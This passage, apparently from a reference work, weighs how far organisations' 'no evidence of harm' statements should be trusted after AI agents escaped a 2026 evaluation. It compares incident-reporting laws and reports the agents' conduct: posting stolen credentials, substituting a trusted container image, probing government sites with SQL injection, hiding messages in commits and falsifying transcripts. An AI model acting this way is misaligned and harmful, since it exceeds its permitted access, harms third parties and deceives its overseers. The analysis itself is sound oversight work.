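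A more basic limitation is that both sources contain incidents that organisations have already admitted were serious. A company that correctly reported no evidence of harm may never appear in either, so neither can show how often absence statements fail. To measure that, somebody would have to collect the statements as organisations publish them, follow each for a year or two, and count how many the speaker or anyone else later contradicted. It would help to record whether each statement described the search for harm, because if the disclosure argument is right, the statements that did should fail less often.

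Even this count would understate the number of errors, since a false statement stays uncorrected until the harm surfaces. With a prior of 0.30 and a d of 0.5, about 18% of absence statements are wrong. If only 40% of the missed harms ever surface, the public will see corrections to about 7% of all absence statements.

One organisation's record can be informative, but a company can lose trust much faster than it regains it. Suppose that half of all companies are careful and have to widen 5% of their first statements, while the rest are careless and have to widen 30%. After one widened statement, the probability that a company is careless rises from 0.5 to 0.86. If its next three statements hold, the probability falls only to 0.71, because careless companies' statements also hold most of the time.

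How much a correction should count against a company's next statement depends on the reason for it. Okta misread records it had, which is a reason to assume lower recall in its next review unless it has changed its methods. LastPass gave an assurance about one system while the theft took place in another, so a reader should first check which systems its next statement covers. OpenAI's later disclosures mostly came from a search that was still running, so they are stronger evidence of how little it had covered in August than of how well it reads its records. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will also issue more corrections than one that stops looking, so a record without corrections is weak evidence of good searches.

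## Four statements from 2026, assessed

The update formula requires values for p and d, which have to be chosen from incomplete information when assessing a real statement, so it is better to use a range for each. The lowest p and the highest d give the lowest posterior, and the highest p and the lowest d give the highest. The ranges below are this reference's own illustrations, because none of the statements included such figures.

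### Hugging Face's software supply chain and public models

Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure covered two possible harms that need separate assessments. Agents might have changed a container image (a ready-to-run packaged program) or another software package that the company publishes, so that customers who installed it would run altered code. They might also have changed a user's public model, dataset or Space, so that people who downloaded it would get a version the owner hadn't uploaded.

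To check its supply chain, Hugging Face compared files with a trusted reference. In *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the July 27 reconstruction, the technology company noze reports that the published images and packages match their expected digests, which are hashes of the files. Even a skilled agent cannot in practice alter a file without changing its hash, so this check would catch almost any change made after publication.

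The comparison could still miss a change in two ways. If the agents could edit the list of expected digests, they could have made it match an altered file. They could also have changed the source code before Hugging Face built the package, in which case the package would match its digest and still contain their change. The agents had write access to source code through an automated account on the code-hosting service GitHub, so somebody had to check the source as well.

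noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches (separate lines of work) or workflow changes. This is hard to square with the unreleased change that agents made to a private repository. OpenAI says that they made it on a branch that no longer exists, and that they also got Hugging Face's automated build system to send a signal over the network.

Most likely, noze left out a qualifier. In Dubach's summary, Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that shipped, which is compatible with OpenAI's account. Or the reviewers may have checked only branches that still existed and missed the deleted one. That would be a reason to doubt their search of the source code, but an unmerged change could not have reached a published package.

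Before the check, tampering was possible but not very likely. The agents had the necessary access and tested what the build system would do, but altering Hugging Face's software would not have given them answers to their test. If p is 0.02 to 0.10 and d is 0.90 to 0.99, the probability after the check that they altered published software is between 0.0002 and 0.011.

The evidence about public models is weaker. The July 27 summary that Schneier quotes is firmer than the July 16 wording, stating that no customer-facing models, datasets or Spaces "were affected" apart from the five datasets the agents accessed. But neither that summary nor noze's account mentions a comparison with trusted copies.

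Such a comparison would also be harder to interpret. Hugging Face knows what its own packages should contain, but often only the owner of a user-uploaded model knows what it should contain. On July 10, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them on the message board. If another agent had used one of these credentials to replace a model, the site would have treated the change as an ordinary upload by the owner and computed a new, valid hash for it. To catch this, Hugging Face would have to compare the model with a copy from before July 10 and ask the owner about any difference.

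Agents certainly wrote to public datasets. They used them to pass commands and stolen data to each other, sometimes hiding these in commits and branches. The harm hypothesis therefore has to cover only changes to what a user would download, and exclude new files that agents left for other agents.

Hugging Face's work on the stolen credentials shows how much a first search can miss. According to noze, the agents had encrypted their traffic, so a simple scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets that investigators found after reproducing the encryption key. If the July 16 finding about public models relied on a scan like that, its d could have been equally low for changes agents made through encrypted commands.

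With the same p of 0.02 to 0.10 and a d of 0.3 to 0.9, the probability that agents altered a public model, dataset or Space ends up between 0.002 and 0.07. The most useful information for narrowing this range would be whether Hugging Face compared public files with copies from before the attack and asked the owners about the differences. If it did, d might be 0.95, and the top of the range would fall from 0.07 to below 0.006.

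### OpenAI's substituted container image

OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had downloaded or run a container image that agents had substituted for a trusted one. The harm hypothesis is that another job did so between July 9, when the attempt began, and July 20, when OpenAI shut down the evaluation.

The substitution happened in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal software store, which keeps local copies of outside images so that machines don't have to download them from the internet. An agent sent a specially crafted request that Artifactory interpreted in two ways, so it fetched the agent's image from an outside account but saved it under the name of a trusted image for CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark.

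The agent had been assigned a target machine to attack. If that machine started from the substituted image, the agent could run any command on it and complete the task without finding the intended weakness. OpenAI says that if its system had later created or restarted such a target, the target could have downloaded the image and run it automatically.

The prior is fairly high because the harm needed no further action by the agent and evaluations kept running for days. But machines often reuse an image they have already downloaded, and any that requested it by hash instead of name would not have accepted the substitute. A p of 0.10 to 0.50 seems reasonable.

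A software store's request log is one of several records that could show a download. It normally lists the time of each request, the name of the image and the requesting machine. But in this case, a download of the substitute would have looked like an ordinary request for the trusted image. Searching the log for the agent's outside account would have found no downloads, however many machines had fetched the substitute. An investigator would need to find every request for the trusted name after the substitution and check what Artifactory sent in reply.

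The machine that received the image would usually keep the image's hash until someone deleted the image or wiped the machine. Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, also records an event when it downloads an image, but by default deletes the event after an hour. If the agent's own target had run the image, the agent's transcript would probably show the agent taking control. OpenAI says none of the transcript tampering it observed affected the logs its own monitors read.

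An image normally has to be downloaded before it can run, so a complete log of downloads would settle both questions. A list of programs that ran would not show whether a machine had downloaded the image without starting it, though that would have done little harm.

In its passage on the substitution, OpenAI does not say which records investigators checked. The company could describe the crafted request in detail, so it evidently had good records of the attack, but these may have been transcripts rather than download logs. The agents also gained administrator control of Artifactory, so its logs may not be reliable. On July 20, OpenAI's responders began wiping compromised machines and rebuilding the cluster, which would have destroyed any records on those machines that nobody had copied.

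Suppose Artifactory's log would show a download with probability 0.8 and the machines' own records would show it with probability 0.6. If OpenAI checked both, and the two sources fail independently, d is 0.92. If it had only the machines' records, d is 0.6, or lower if the machines were wiped. For a d of 0.5 to 0.95, the posterior is between 0.006 and 0.33. The review by Wijk and colleagues cannot narrow this range much, because it stopped at July 13 and a machine could have downloaded the image in the following week.

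Readers most need to know whether a log of requests for the CyberGym image survived where the agents could not edit it. If it did, and investigators checked it for the whole period, d would be at least 0.95 and the posterior at most 0.05.

### The Australian Medicare statistics portal

People enrolled in Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, mainly want to know whether the OpenAI agent obtained their personal records. An assurance that it did not could rest on a search of the server's logs or on the absence of such records from the portal. According to Martin, the portal is a public tool for generating reports on the use of Medicare services and spending on medicines. If it held only totals, the agent could not have taken a patient's history from it, and no one needs to search the logs to establish that.

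"We did not find it" and "it could not have happened" lower the probability of harm in different ways. A search lowers that probability through d, while a description of the system lowers p itself by making it less likely that the agent could have done the harm.

Someone who has heard only that an agent got into a Medicare portal might give a 0.5 chance that the server could reach patients' records and a 0.2 chance that the agent took some if it could, which makes p 0.10. Learning that the portal only produces statistics might lower the 0.5 to 0.10, and p to 0.02. A search that found nothing would need a d of about 0.82 to lower p as much.

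Unlike an assurance based on a search, one based on the design of the system does not weaken when logs expire, and an agent cannot defeat it by hiding what it did. But if the description of the system is wrong, the assurance is worth nothing, and the organisation may not notice because it has not looked for harm.

The dispute over how the agent got in is a reason to check the description. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent got around blocks that had repeatedly refused its requests and reached "non-public files". For The Record, Martin reviewed archived copies of the site and found a less dramatic possibility. The portal had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also allowed guest access, which signs in any visitor without a password. The site's code sent visitors who wanted Medicare statistics to the guest address.

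The same code listed internal file names and showed how the server's folders were arranged, which may explain Albanese's remark that the agent had obtained internal file names. If Martin is right, the government described material as non-public when anyone could get it from its website. It could also be mistaken about what else the server could reach.

The script that Martin quotes was archived in April 2025, 14 months before the agent's visit, so it shows where the site sent visitors then, but not what the agent did in June 2026 or which requests the server refused. Only the unreleased logs could show that, and OpenAI declined to answer Martin's detailed questions about the technique.

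How the agent got in also matters less to patients than to the argument over whether this was a hack. An open address makes the agent's behaviour look more innocent, but it also makes whatever is behind it easier to reach. Patients also can't assume that an agent would stop at the open address. Martin reports Transluce's finding that the same groups of agents used genuine attack techniques in May and June, and that their targets included another Australian health agency's site.

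Albanese also said that the agent had written files to an internal server. This is a separate harm, because a planted file could give an intruder a way back in. Martin suggests that the files may have been chart images. Since at least 2018, the portal had saved a date-stamped image in a temporary folder whenever a visitor requested a chart. If those were the files, Albanese's claim would be true, but every visitor who requested a chart would have written files to the server too.

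One would expect files to be written whether the agent had planted something or only asked for a chart, so their presence barely helps to tell which happened. A list of the files would probably show which, because the names of chart images would include the expected type, location and date. The server's operator could produce the list without OpenAI's help.

Suppose that if the agent could reach personal records, the chance that it took some is between 0.1 and 0.4. With even odds that it could reach them, the starting p is 0.05 to 0.20. If the description of the portal lowers the chance that it could reach them to between 0.02 and 0.20, the posterior is between 0.002 and 0.08. It would be most useful to know whether the statistics server had a connection to any database of individual patients, or a stored password for one.

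Patients might still reasonably ask what counts as a personal record. In 2016, Australia's health department withdrew a supposedly anonymous Medicare billing dataset after University of Melbourne researchers decrypted the doctors' ID numbers. Totals for a whole state are much safer than individual bills, but a total for a rare treatment in a small area may describe only one or two people.

### The US education and Canadian archive websites

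For the two government websites in Transluce's report, the harm hypothesis is that agents obtained information from them that was not public.

In the US case, Cable and colleagues found that agents sent more than 200,000 requests on June 17 to the Civil Rights Data Collection, a Department of Education website of school statistics. The agents were apparently trying to answer a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark of difficult web searches. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests that the agents were OpenAI's, although anyone could add such a tag.

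The agents tried several odd values where the site expected a state's number, including 0, −1, 999 and an empty space. Within 40 seconds they sent "1 OR 1=1", which also failed to get anything extra from the site. This input is a textbook SQL injection, an attempt to get a website's database to treat a visitor's input as part of a command. Since 1 always equals 1, a badly built site might return the records for every state instead of one.

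In the Canadian case, agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 sent 899 requests to the collection search at Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9. Thirteen of the requests, about 1.4%, contained attack code. The researchers describe these attempts as rudimentary and apparently unsuccessful.

The prior probability of harm is low for both sites. The attacks were crude, and the agents were looking for school statistics and century-old divorce records, so they had little reason to take anything confidential. A p of 0.01 to 0.05 seems high enough.

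Transluce found no access to non-public information, but it searched only two datasets, from the web service urlquery.net and the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt. Its search of these was probably good. Agents sent requests through the archive, which saves what a site sends back, so the researchers could check whether an attack had returned anything unusual. They could not see requests sent by any other route. If between 50% and 90% of any successful access would have passed through these two services, and the researchers would have recognised it 90% to 95% of the time, d is roughly 0.45 to 0.85.

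The agencies are in a better position, because their servers receive every request regardless of its route. Their statements show little sign that they used this advantage. On September 25, 100 days after the attempt, Cable and colleagues told the Department of Education about it. They report that a spokesperson later said the department had observed no impact to its services. That is good evidence that 200,000 requests did not bring the website down, but very weak evidence about whether data was exposed, because a site can leak confidential records and still work normally.

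The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security responded on September 29 with its *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026), which reports "no indication that government systems have been compromised at this time". This at least addresses the right kind of harm, but the statement doesn't mention Library and Archives Canada or any search of its logs, and the Centre was still assessing the reports. BetaKit's *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (2026) connects the statement to the archive by reporting that Transluce had alerted the Centre.

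The Centre also pointed out that public websites routinely receive malicious requests, and that these do not by themselves indicate a successful attack. This is a fair reason for a low prior, but it is not evidence that these particular requests failed. A reader who has already chosen a p of 0.01 to 0.05 for this reason should not lower it again.

For stolen data, d is not much above 0.4 for either agency's statement, and it may be only 0.1 for the American one. If the agencies' searches were independent of Transluce's, the combined d for each site is roughly 0.5 to 0.9, which gives a posterior between 0.001 and 0.03. If the agencies looked up only the requests that Transluce had listed, their searches added almost nothing, because Transluce could already see the responses to those requests. It would help most to know whether each agency searched its server logs for similar requests that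 arrived by other routes.

The words "at this time" in the Canadian statement turned out to matter. On November 30, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) announced that the government had detected unauthorised activity inside its networks over the previous several weeks, and attributed it to malicious actors using AI-enabled tools. The announcement doesn't connect this activity to the archive's website, and most or all of it may have begun after September, so it doesn't show that the earlier statement was wrong. But anyone who still relied on that statement in November to judge the safety of Canadian government systems in general would have been misled.

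### Ranking the statements

The table ranks the statements by how much they should reduce the odds of harm, using one illustrative value of d from each range. Hugging Face's statement has two rows because its two findings differ so much. The Medicare row shows the d a search would need to have the same effect as the description of the portal.

| Rank | Statement | Range of d | Value used | Odds of harm divided by |
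|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hugging Face: published software not altered | 0.90–0.99 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 2 | Medicare portal: no personal records taken | 0.61–0.97 | 0.82 | about 5 |
| 3 | OpenAI: no other workload used the substituted image | 0.50–0.95 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 4 | US education and Canadian archive sites: no non-public data taken | 0.50–0.90 | 0.70 | about 3 |
| 5 | Hugging Face: public models, datasets and Spaces not altered | 0.30–0.90 | 0.60 | 2.5 |

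If a reader gives every harm the same prior probability, the order is the same at 0.05 and 0.30. The order changes if the reader gives each harm its own prior and measures the fall in probability in percentage points.

| Statement | Posterior from 0.05 | Posterior from 0.30 | Change from its own prior | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, published software | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.05 to 0.003 | 4.7 |
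| Medicare portal | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 to 0.02 | 8 |
| OpenAI, substituted image | 0.013 | 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.10 | 20 |
| US and Canadian sites | 0.016 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.006 | 1.4 |
| Hugging Face, public models | 0.021 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.02 | 2.9 |

By this measure, OpenAI's statement ranks first and Hugging Face's finding about its published software ranks only third. OpenAI's statement concerns the most likely of the five harms, so there was more probability to remove, even though its search was no better. That harm is still the most likely of the five after taking the statement into account. The statements about the US and Canadian sites rank last mainly because few readers had reason to worry about those sites to begin with.

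The value of the Medicare assurance depends most on what the reader already knew. The calculation is for a reader who at first saw a 50% chance that the server could reach patients' records. A reader who already knew that the portal only produced public statistics would learn almost nothing from the assurance, so for that reader it belongs at the bottom of both rankings.

Uncertainty about d could also change the order, since the ranges overlap. With an intact download log, OpenAI's finding would be about level with the top of the first table. Hugging Face's finding about public models would move from last place to about the same level if the company had compared those files with copies from before the attack.

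## What reporting rules ask for now

In all four cases above, the range for d stayed wide because the organisation left out some fact about its search. A law could require organisations to report such facts. It could also determine whether an organisation must act as if the harm occurred when the relevant records are missing, or whether the people affected hear nothing. Under most current rules they hear nothing, and none of the rules covered here clearly requires an organisation to tell the public what it searched.

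### The presumption of breach in US health privacy law

HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, is the main exception. It applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them, so it would cover an AI developer only in that last role. The current text of its breach rule is in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. If somebody obtains, views, uses or discloses health information in a way the privacy rules forbid, section 164.402 presumes a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a "low probability" that the information has been compromised. Its risk assessment must consider at least four factors:

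- the type and amount of information, and how easily someone could identify patients from it
- who used or received the information without permission
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk

The result of a search matters mainly for the third factor. When the US health department (HHS) issued the rule, it gave the example of a stolen laptop that the owner recovers, where a forensic examination indicates that nobody opened the files. The second and fourth factors can lower the probability without a search, for instance if a hospital mistakenly sends a file to another hospital, which confirms that it destroyed the file.

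The rule predates AI agents, and an agent's purpose could count for or against reporting. An agent looking for test answers has little use for a patient's diagnosis, but its transcript may store a copy of everything it read.

HHS has not said what probability of compromise counts as low. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and an organisation starts with a probability of 0.30. It then needs a search with a d of at least 0.88 to reach the threshold. In the earlier example where the surviving logs covered 72% of the activity, even a perfect review left the probability at 0.11, so the organisation would have to notify its patients.

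If the organisation decides not to notify anyone, it must also be able to prove that there was no breach. Otherwise it must tell each affected person within 60 days of discovering the breach. The 60 days start when it would have known of the breach with reasonable diligence, so it can't gain time by ignoring an alert.

HHS's *Ransomware and HIPAA* applies the presumption to attacks that lock a victim's files. HHS treats the locking itself as a disclosure, because the attackers have taken control of the data. The victim must therefore presume a breach even if nothing suggests that data left its network. HHS suggests evidence that could rebut this presumption, such as the exact type of malware, what its makers designed it to do, and any attempts to send data to the attackers' servers. In some of Sophos' ransomware cases, investigators could not rule out theft because the firewall logs were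 missing. A hospital in that position would normally have to notify its patients.

However, the presumption applies only after a forbidden use or disclosure, and HHS says that whether malware on a server amounts to one depends on the facts. If an intruder could have read patient records but left no trace of doing so, the hospital can argue that no disclosure took place. The Federal Trade Commission's parallel rule for health apps and similar companies outside HIPAA is stricter, because it treats unauthorised access to data as acquisition unless the company has reliable evidence to the contrary.

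HIPAA notices must describe what happened, the types of information involved, what the organisation is doing to investigate and how patients can protect themselves. They don't have to list which records investigators searched. HHS requires organisations to document their risk assessments, but an organisation that finds a low probability of compromise doesn't have to publish its assessment or notify patients.

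### Rules that depend on known or likely harm

Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. European regulators interpret "aware" as being reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A company with missing logs may not reach that certainty, so the 72 hours may not start, although it must still investigate promptly. Once it is aware of a breach, it can forgo notifying the authority only if it can show that a risk is unlikely. It must tell the people affected only if a high risk to them is likely.

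The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates these regulators, addressed lack of evidence in its 2021 guidelines on breach notification. Because some malware can edit logs, the board says a company that kept no copy of its logs on a separate server can't treat the lack of a log entry as proof that nobody took data, even after a thorough investigation.

A report under Article 33 must give the nature of the breach, the approximate numbers of people and records, the likely consequences and the company's response. Like HIPAA, Article 33 does not explicitly require a description of the search. The company must document every breach so that the authority can check the company's decisions.

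In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that companies would have to report a breach to authorities only if it was likely to cause a high risk, and extending the deadline to 96 hours. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss from after July 24, 2026, describes the GDPR changes as still going through a separate legislative process. If they pass, a company that can't tell how serious a breach was will have more leeway not to report it.

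The US securities rule on cyber incidents protects investors, so reporting depends instead on whether an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A public company must file a report within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it can't unreasonably delay that decision. The report must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely impact on the company. If the company doesn't yet have some of this information, it must say so in the report.

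A large company might lose 10,000 customers' records without any material effect on its business, and would then have nothing to file under this rule. Missing logs can also make an incident look less important than it was. A company that does file may omit technical details if disclosing them would hamper its response, and it doesn't have to describe its search for evidence of harm.

### The EU AI Act

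The EU's AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents. The better-known one, *Article 73*, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The provider must report an incident to national authorities once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It has at most 15 days from when it becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

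The provider therefore doesn't need proof of what caused the harm, but the harm itself must have happened. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended law, defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
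- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Theft of private data could qualify under the third, since the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. But a provider whose logs don't show whether its agent took any data could conclude it had no incident to report.

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026. The July amendments left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. On the most natural reading, providers therefore have nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

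The European Commission opened a consultation on how to apply the article (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It planned to finish the guidance during 2026 but does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

The second duty, in Article 55, is more relevant to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing it from August 2, 2026.

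Providers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which contains the details. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the code's obligations apply throughout a model's life, not only after release. The code requires providers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and to submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A report must include the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the available material showing the model's involvement. Of all the rules here, that last requirement comes closest to asking for a description of the search, but it doesn't require a list of everything investigators examined. The report goes to the AI Office, not to the public.

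It is uncertain whether either duty covers an agent that escapes from a test. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. That exception refers to planned trials, so an accidental escape doesn't fit it well. Most agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased model, but some ran on one that was already public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. OpenAI did inform the AI Office.

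*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents occurred, where these affected the EU, and how the companies changed their safety practices in response. A company's incident count can be too low, as Anthropic's was before it found its fourth incident in August.

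The AI Office could ask for more under the July amendments, which allow it to order a company to keep all data and documents needed to assess compliance for AI systems the company builds on its own models. Like the demand that state attorneys general sent to OpenAI, such an order protects only records that still exist. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

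### US state laws and OpenAI's framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a 72-hour limit.

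Both laws, and Illinois' SB 315, define these incidents identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but it applies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, the model did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and the incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

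Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face incident met all three conditions. They noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The discovery in August that agents had falsified some of their transcripts makes the first condition easier to satisfy. But the third is still doubtful, because the incident caused limited financial harm and no physical injury.

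They also object that the laws require developers to know too much in advance. A developer may be unable to tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the public faces a greater risk, until someone investigates, and reporting laws exist partly to prompt that investigation. In terms of d, a developer with poor records is less likely to find anything it must report. Even when it reports, the laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

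Arnold and Llerena list the questions that better laws should make companies answer, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long detection took and whether any harm is continuing. They do not ask which records OpenAI searched for harm to others, although the answer about continuing harm depends on which records it searched.

OpenAI released its September disclosure framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. These reports start from what a model did, so OpenAI doesn't have to establish harm before publishing one. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI was introducing an internal process for raising safety issues along with the framework.

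The table compares the legal duties as of December 2026.

| Rule | What starts the duty | Time limit | If records of the harm are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA breach rule | A forbidden use or disclosure, unless compromise is improbable | 60 days | The organisation usually has to notify |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Awareness of a breach, unless a risk is unlikely | 72 hours | Depends on whether the company already knows of a breach |
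| US securities rule | The company decides that the incident is material | 4 business days | There may be nothing to file |
| AI Act, Article 73 (no practical effect before December 2027) | A serious incident that the system probably caused | 2 to 15 days | There may be nothing to report |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a top general-purpose model | No undue delay; 5 days for cyber breaches under the code | There may be nothing to report |
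| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days or 24 hours | There may be nothing to report |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | There may be nothing to report |

### Should organisations have to disprove harm?

The main argument for a presumption of harm is that it removes a reward for keeping poor records. Imagine 100 intrusions at hospitals with good logs and 100 at hospitals with none, with patient data taken in 30 cases in each group. Investigators detect 90% of the thefts at hospitals with good logs (d = 0.9) and none at the others (d = 0). The presumption requires a hospital to notify its patients unless the probability of theft is below, say, 5%, while the alternative requires notice only if the hospital finds the theft.

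| Hospitals | Rule | Intrusions that lead to notices | Needless notices | Thefts that patients never hear about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good logs | Presumption | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Good logs | Only if found | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| No logs | Presumption | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| No logs | Only if found | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The presumption makes no difference to hospitals with good logs, because a null result leaves them with a probability of 0.04. Hospitals without logs go from never notifying anyone to always doing so. If hospitals have to notify only after finding theft, a hospital can avoid 27 embarrassing notices by switching its logs off.

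The incentive to improve logging is uneven, however, because better logging doesn't reduce the number of notices a hospital must send until d reaches about 0.88. At a d of 0.6, the probability is still 0.15 after a hospital finds nothing, so it has to send as many notices as one that kept no logs. It is also hard to show that the presumption has improved logging, because HIPAA's security rule separately requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data.

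HHS moved from one approach to the other. From 2009, its interim rule required a notice only if there was a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm to the patient. *At long last HHS unveils modifications* (2013) quotes HHS as explaining that some people may have read this as a much higher threshold than it had intended. In the Federal Register (2013), HHS called the replacement a "more objective standard".

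Bloomberg BNA reported that most people who commented on the earlier rule wanted to keep the harm test. The law firm Verrill objected that the presumption would catch cases where one would expect a low probability of compromise. TeachPrivacy, a privacy training company, describes a similar complaint about the ransomware guidance and the criticism that HHS never clearly defined "compromise". In the example above, 70 of the 100 notices from hospitals without logs are needless, and patients who receive many needless notices may start to ignore all notices.

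The presumption may rarely change the outcome. In its *Summary of the New HIPAA/HITECH Omnibus Regulation*, the law firm Wiley expected the old and new tests to lead to the same decision in most cases, though clearly not all. If so, the presumption produces few extra notices and protects few extra patients.

There is better evidence that notices in general do some good. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* that US state notification laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. In a RAND survey published in 2016, 62% of people who recalled receiving a notice said they had accepted the company's offer of free credit monitoring. This suggests that most people don't ignore notices, though neither study tested what happens when most notices are unnecessary.

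The harm a needless notice does also depends on what the recipient can do in response. Replacing an access token is easy, but someone who learns that a stranger may have read their diagnosis can do little except worry.

Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the presumption only to reports to a regulator. Organisations would tell the public once harm was likely, much as the GDPR sets a lower threshold for notifying authorities than for notifying individuals. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a law can cover more incidents if each report takes little work. But regulators can be overwhelmed too. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission is trying to limit overlapping reports and reporting fatigue in its draft.

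The second objection is that the presumption punishes organisations that had no reason to keep detailed logs, or could not get them. In the 2023 attack on Microsoft's email service, the log that revealed the intrusion was available only with a premium licence. The teacher who built the chemistry wiki had little reason to prepare for visits from AI agents.

Under HIPAA, an organisation doesn't have to assess the risk or notify anyone if it has encrypted its data to the required standard and the intruder can't decrypt them. A small clinic can therefore protect itself without paying for years of log storage. HHS warns that the exemption doesn't apply if the data are already decrypted when the intruder reaches them, as they would be on a laptop in use. An AI agent with a working login would usually see decrypted data too.

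For AI incidents, a more complete answer is to place the burden of proof on the developer, who runs the agents, can record everything they do at little extra cost, and has good reason to expect that somebody will need the records. HIPAA places it on whoever holds the data, usually the victim of the attack. A law could presume that an agent accessed any non-public data it could reach unless the developer's records show otherwise, so the teacher would not have to prove anything.

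The presumption would work best for questions that complete transcripts can answer, such as which files an agent opened. For other questions, a developer could end up notifying thousands of websites even though its agents' visits did no harm.

Even with the right presumption in a reporting rule, people who receive a notice get too little information. Under HIPAA, a hospital that has confirmed a data theft can send patients almost the same letter as a hospital that merely lacks the logs to rule one out.

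## A report that says what was searched

Plant inspectors, vets and medical researchers also have to report when they've looked for something and not found it, and each group has written rules for doing so. The reporting form proposed here takes most of its fields from those rules. No organisation uses the form yet. The numbers in the examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

### Rules for reporting an absence in other fields

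Countries that import grain or fruit want to know which pests the exporting country has. Under the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), each country's plant protection agency declares whether a pest is present or absent. The IPPC's *Determination of pest status in an area* (2017), a reprint of rules from 1998, let an agency declare "Absent: no pest records" if its general monitoring had never found the pest. An agency that had run a dedicated survey could add "confirmed by survey", so an importer could tell whether anyone had looked for that pest specifically.

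The IPPC's *Determination of pest status in an area* (2021) replaced those rules with stricter ones. An agency can now report a pest as absent and not recorded only if its surveillance supports that conclusion. Having little information because of poor surveillance "does not constitute a basis for determining pest absence". The agency has to give the area and the date, and it should say so if it can't determine whether the pest is there. It must also supply its evidence if another country's agency asks.

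The revision dropped the "confirmed by survey" label, which was useful. It also dropped a table that ranked records by reliability, from those identified by a specialist to those whose collector is unknown.

Vets go further and put a number on their searches. *Animal health surveillance* (2022), a chapter of the World Organisation for Animal Health's code for land animals, defines "confidence" as the probability that surveillance would detect an infection if the population were infected, which is the same quantity as d. A country has to show, at a chosen level of confidence, that any infection affects less than a specified share of its animals, because no survey can prove that none are infected.

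Suppose vets test 300 cattle, chosen at random from a very large population, with a test that never misses an infection. If 1% of the cattle are infected, the chance that at least one tests positive is:

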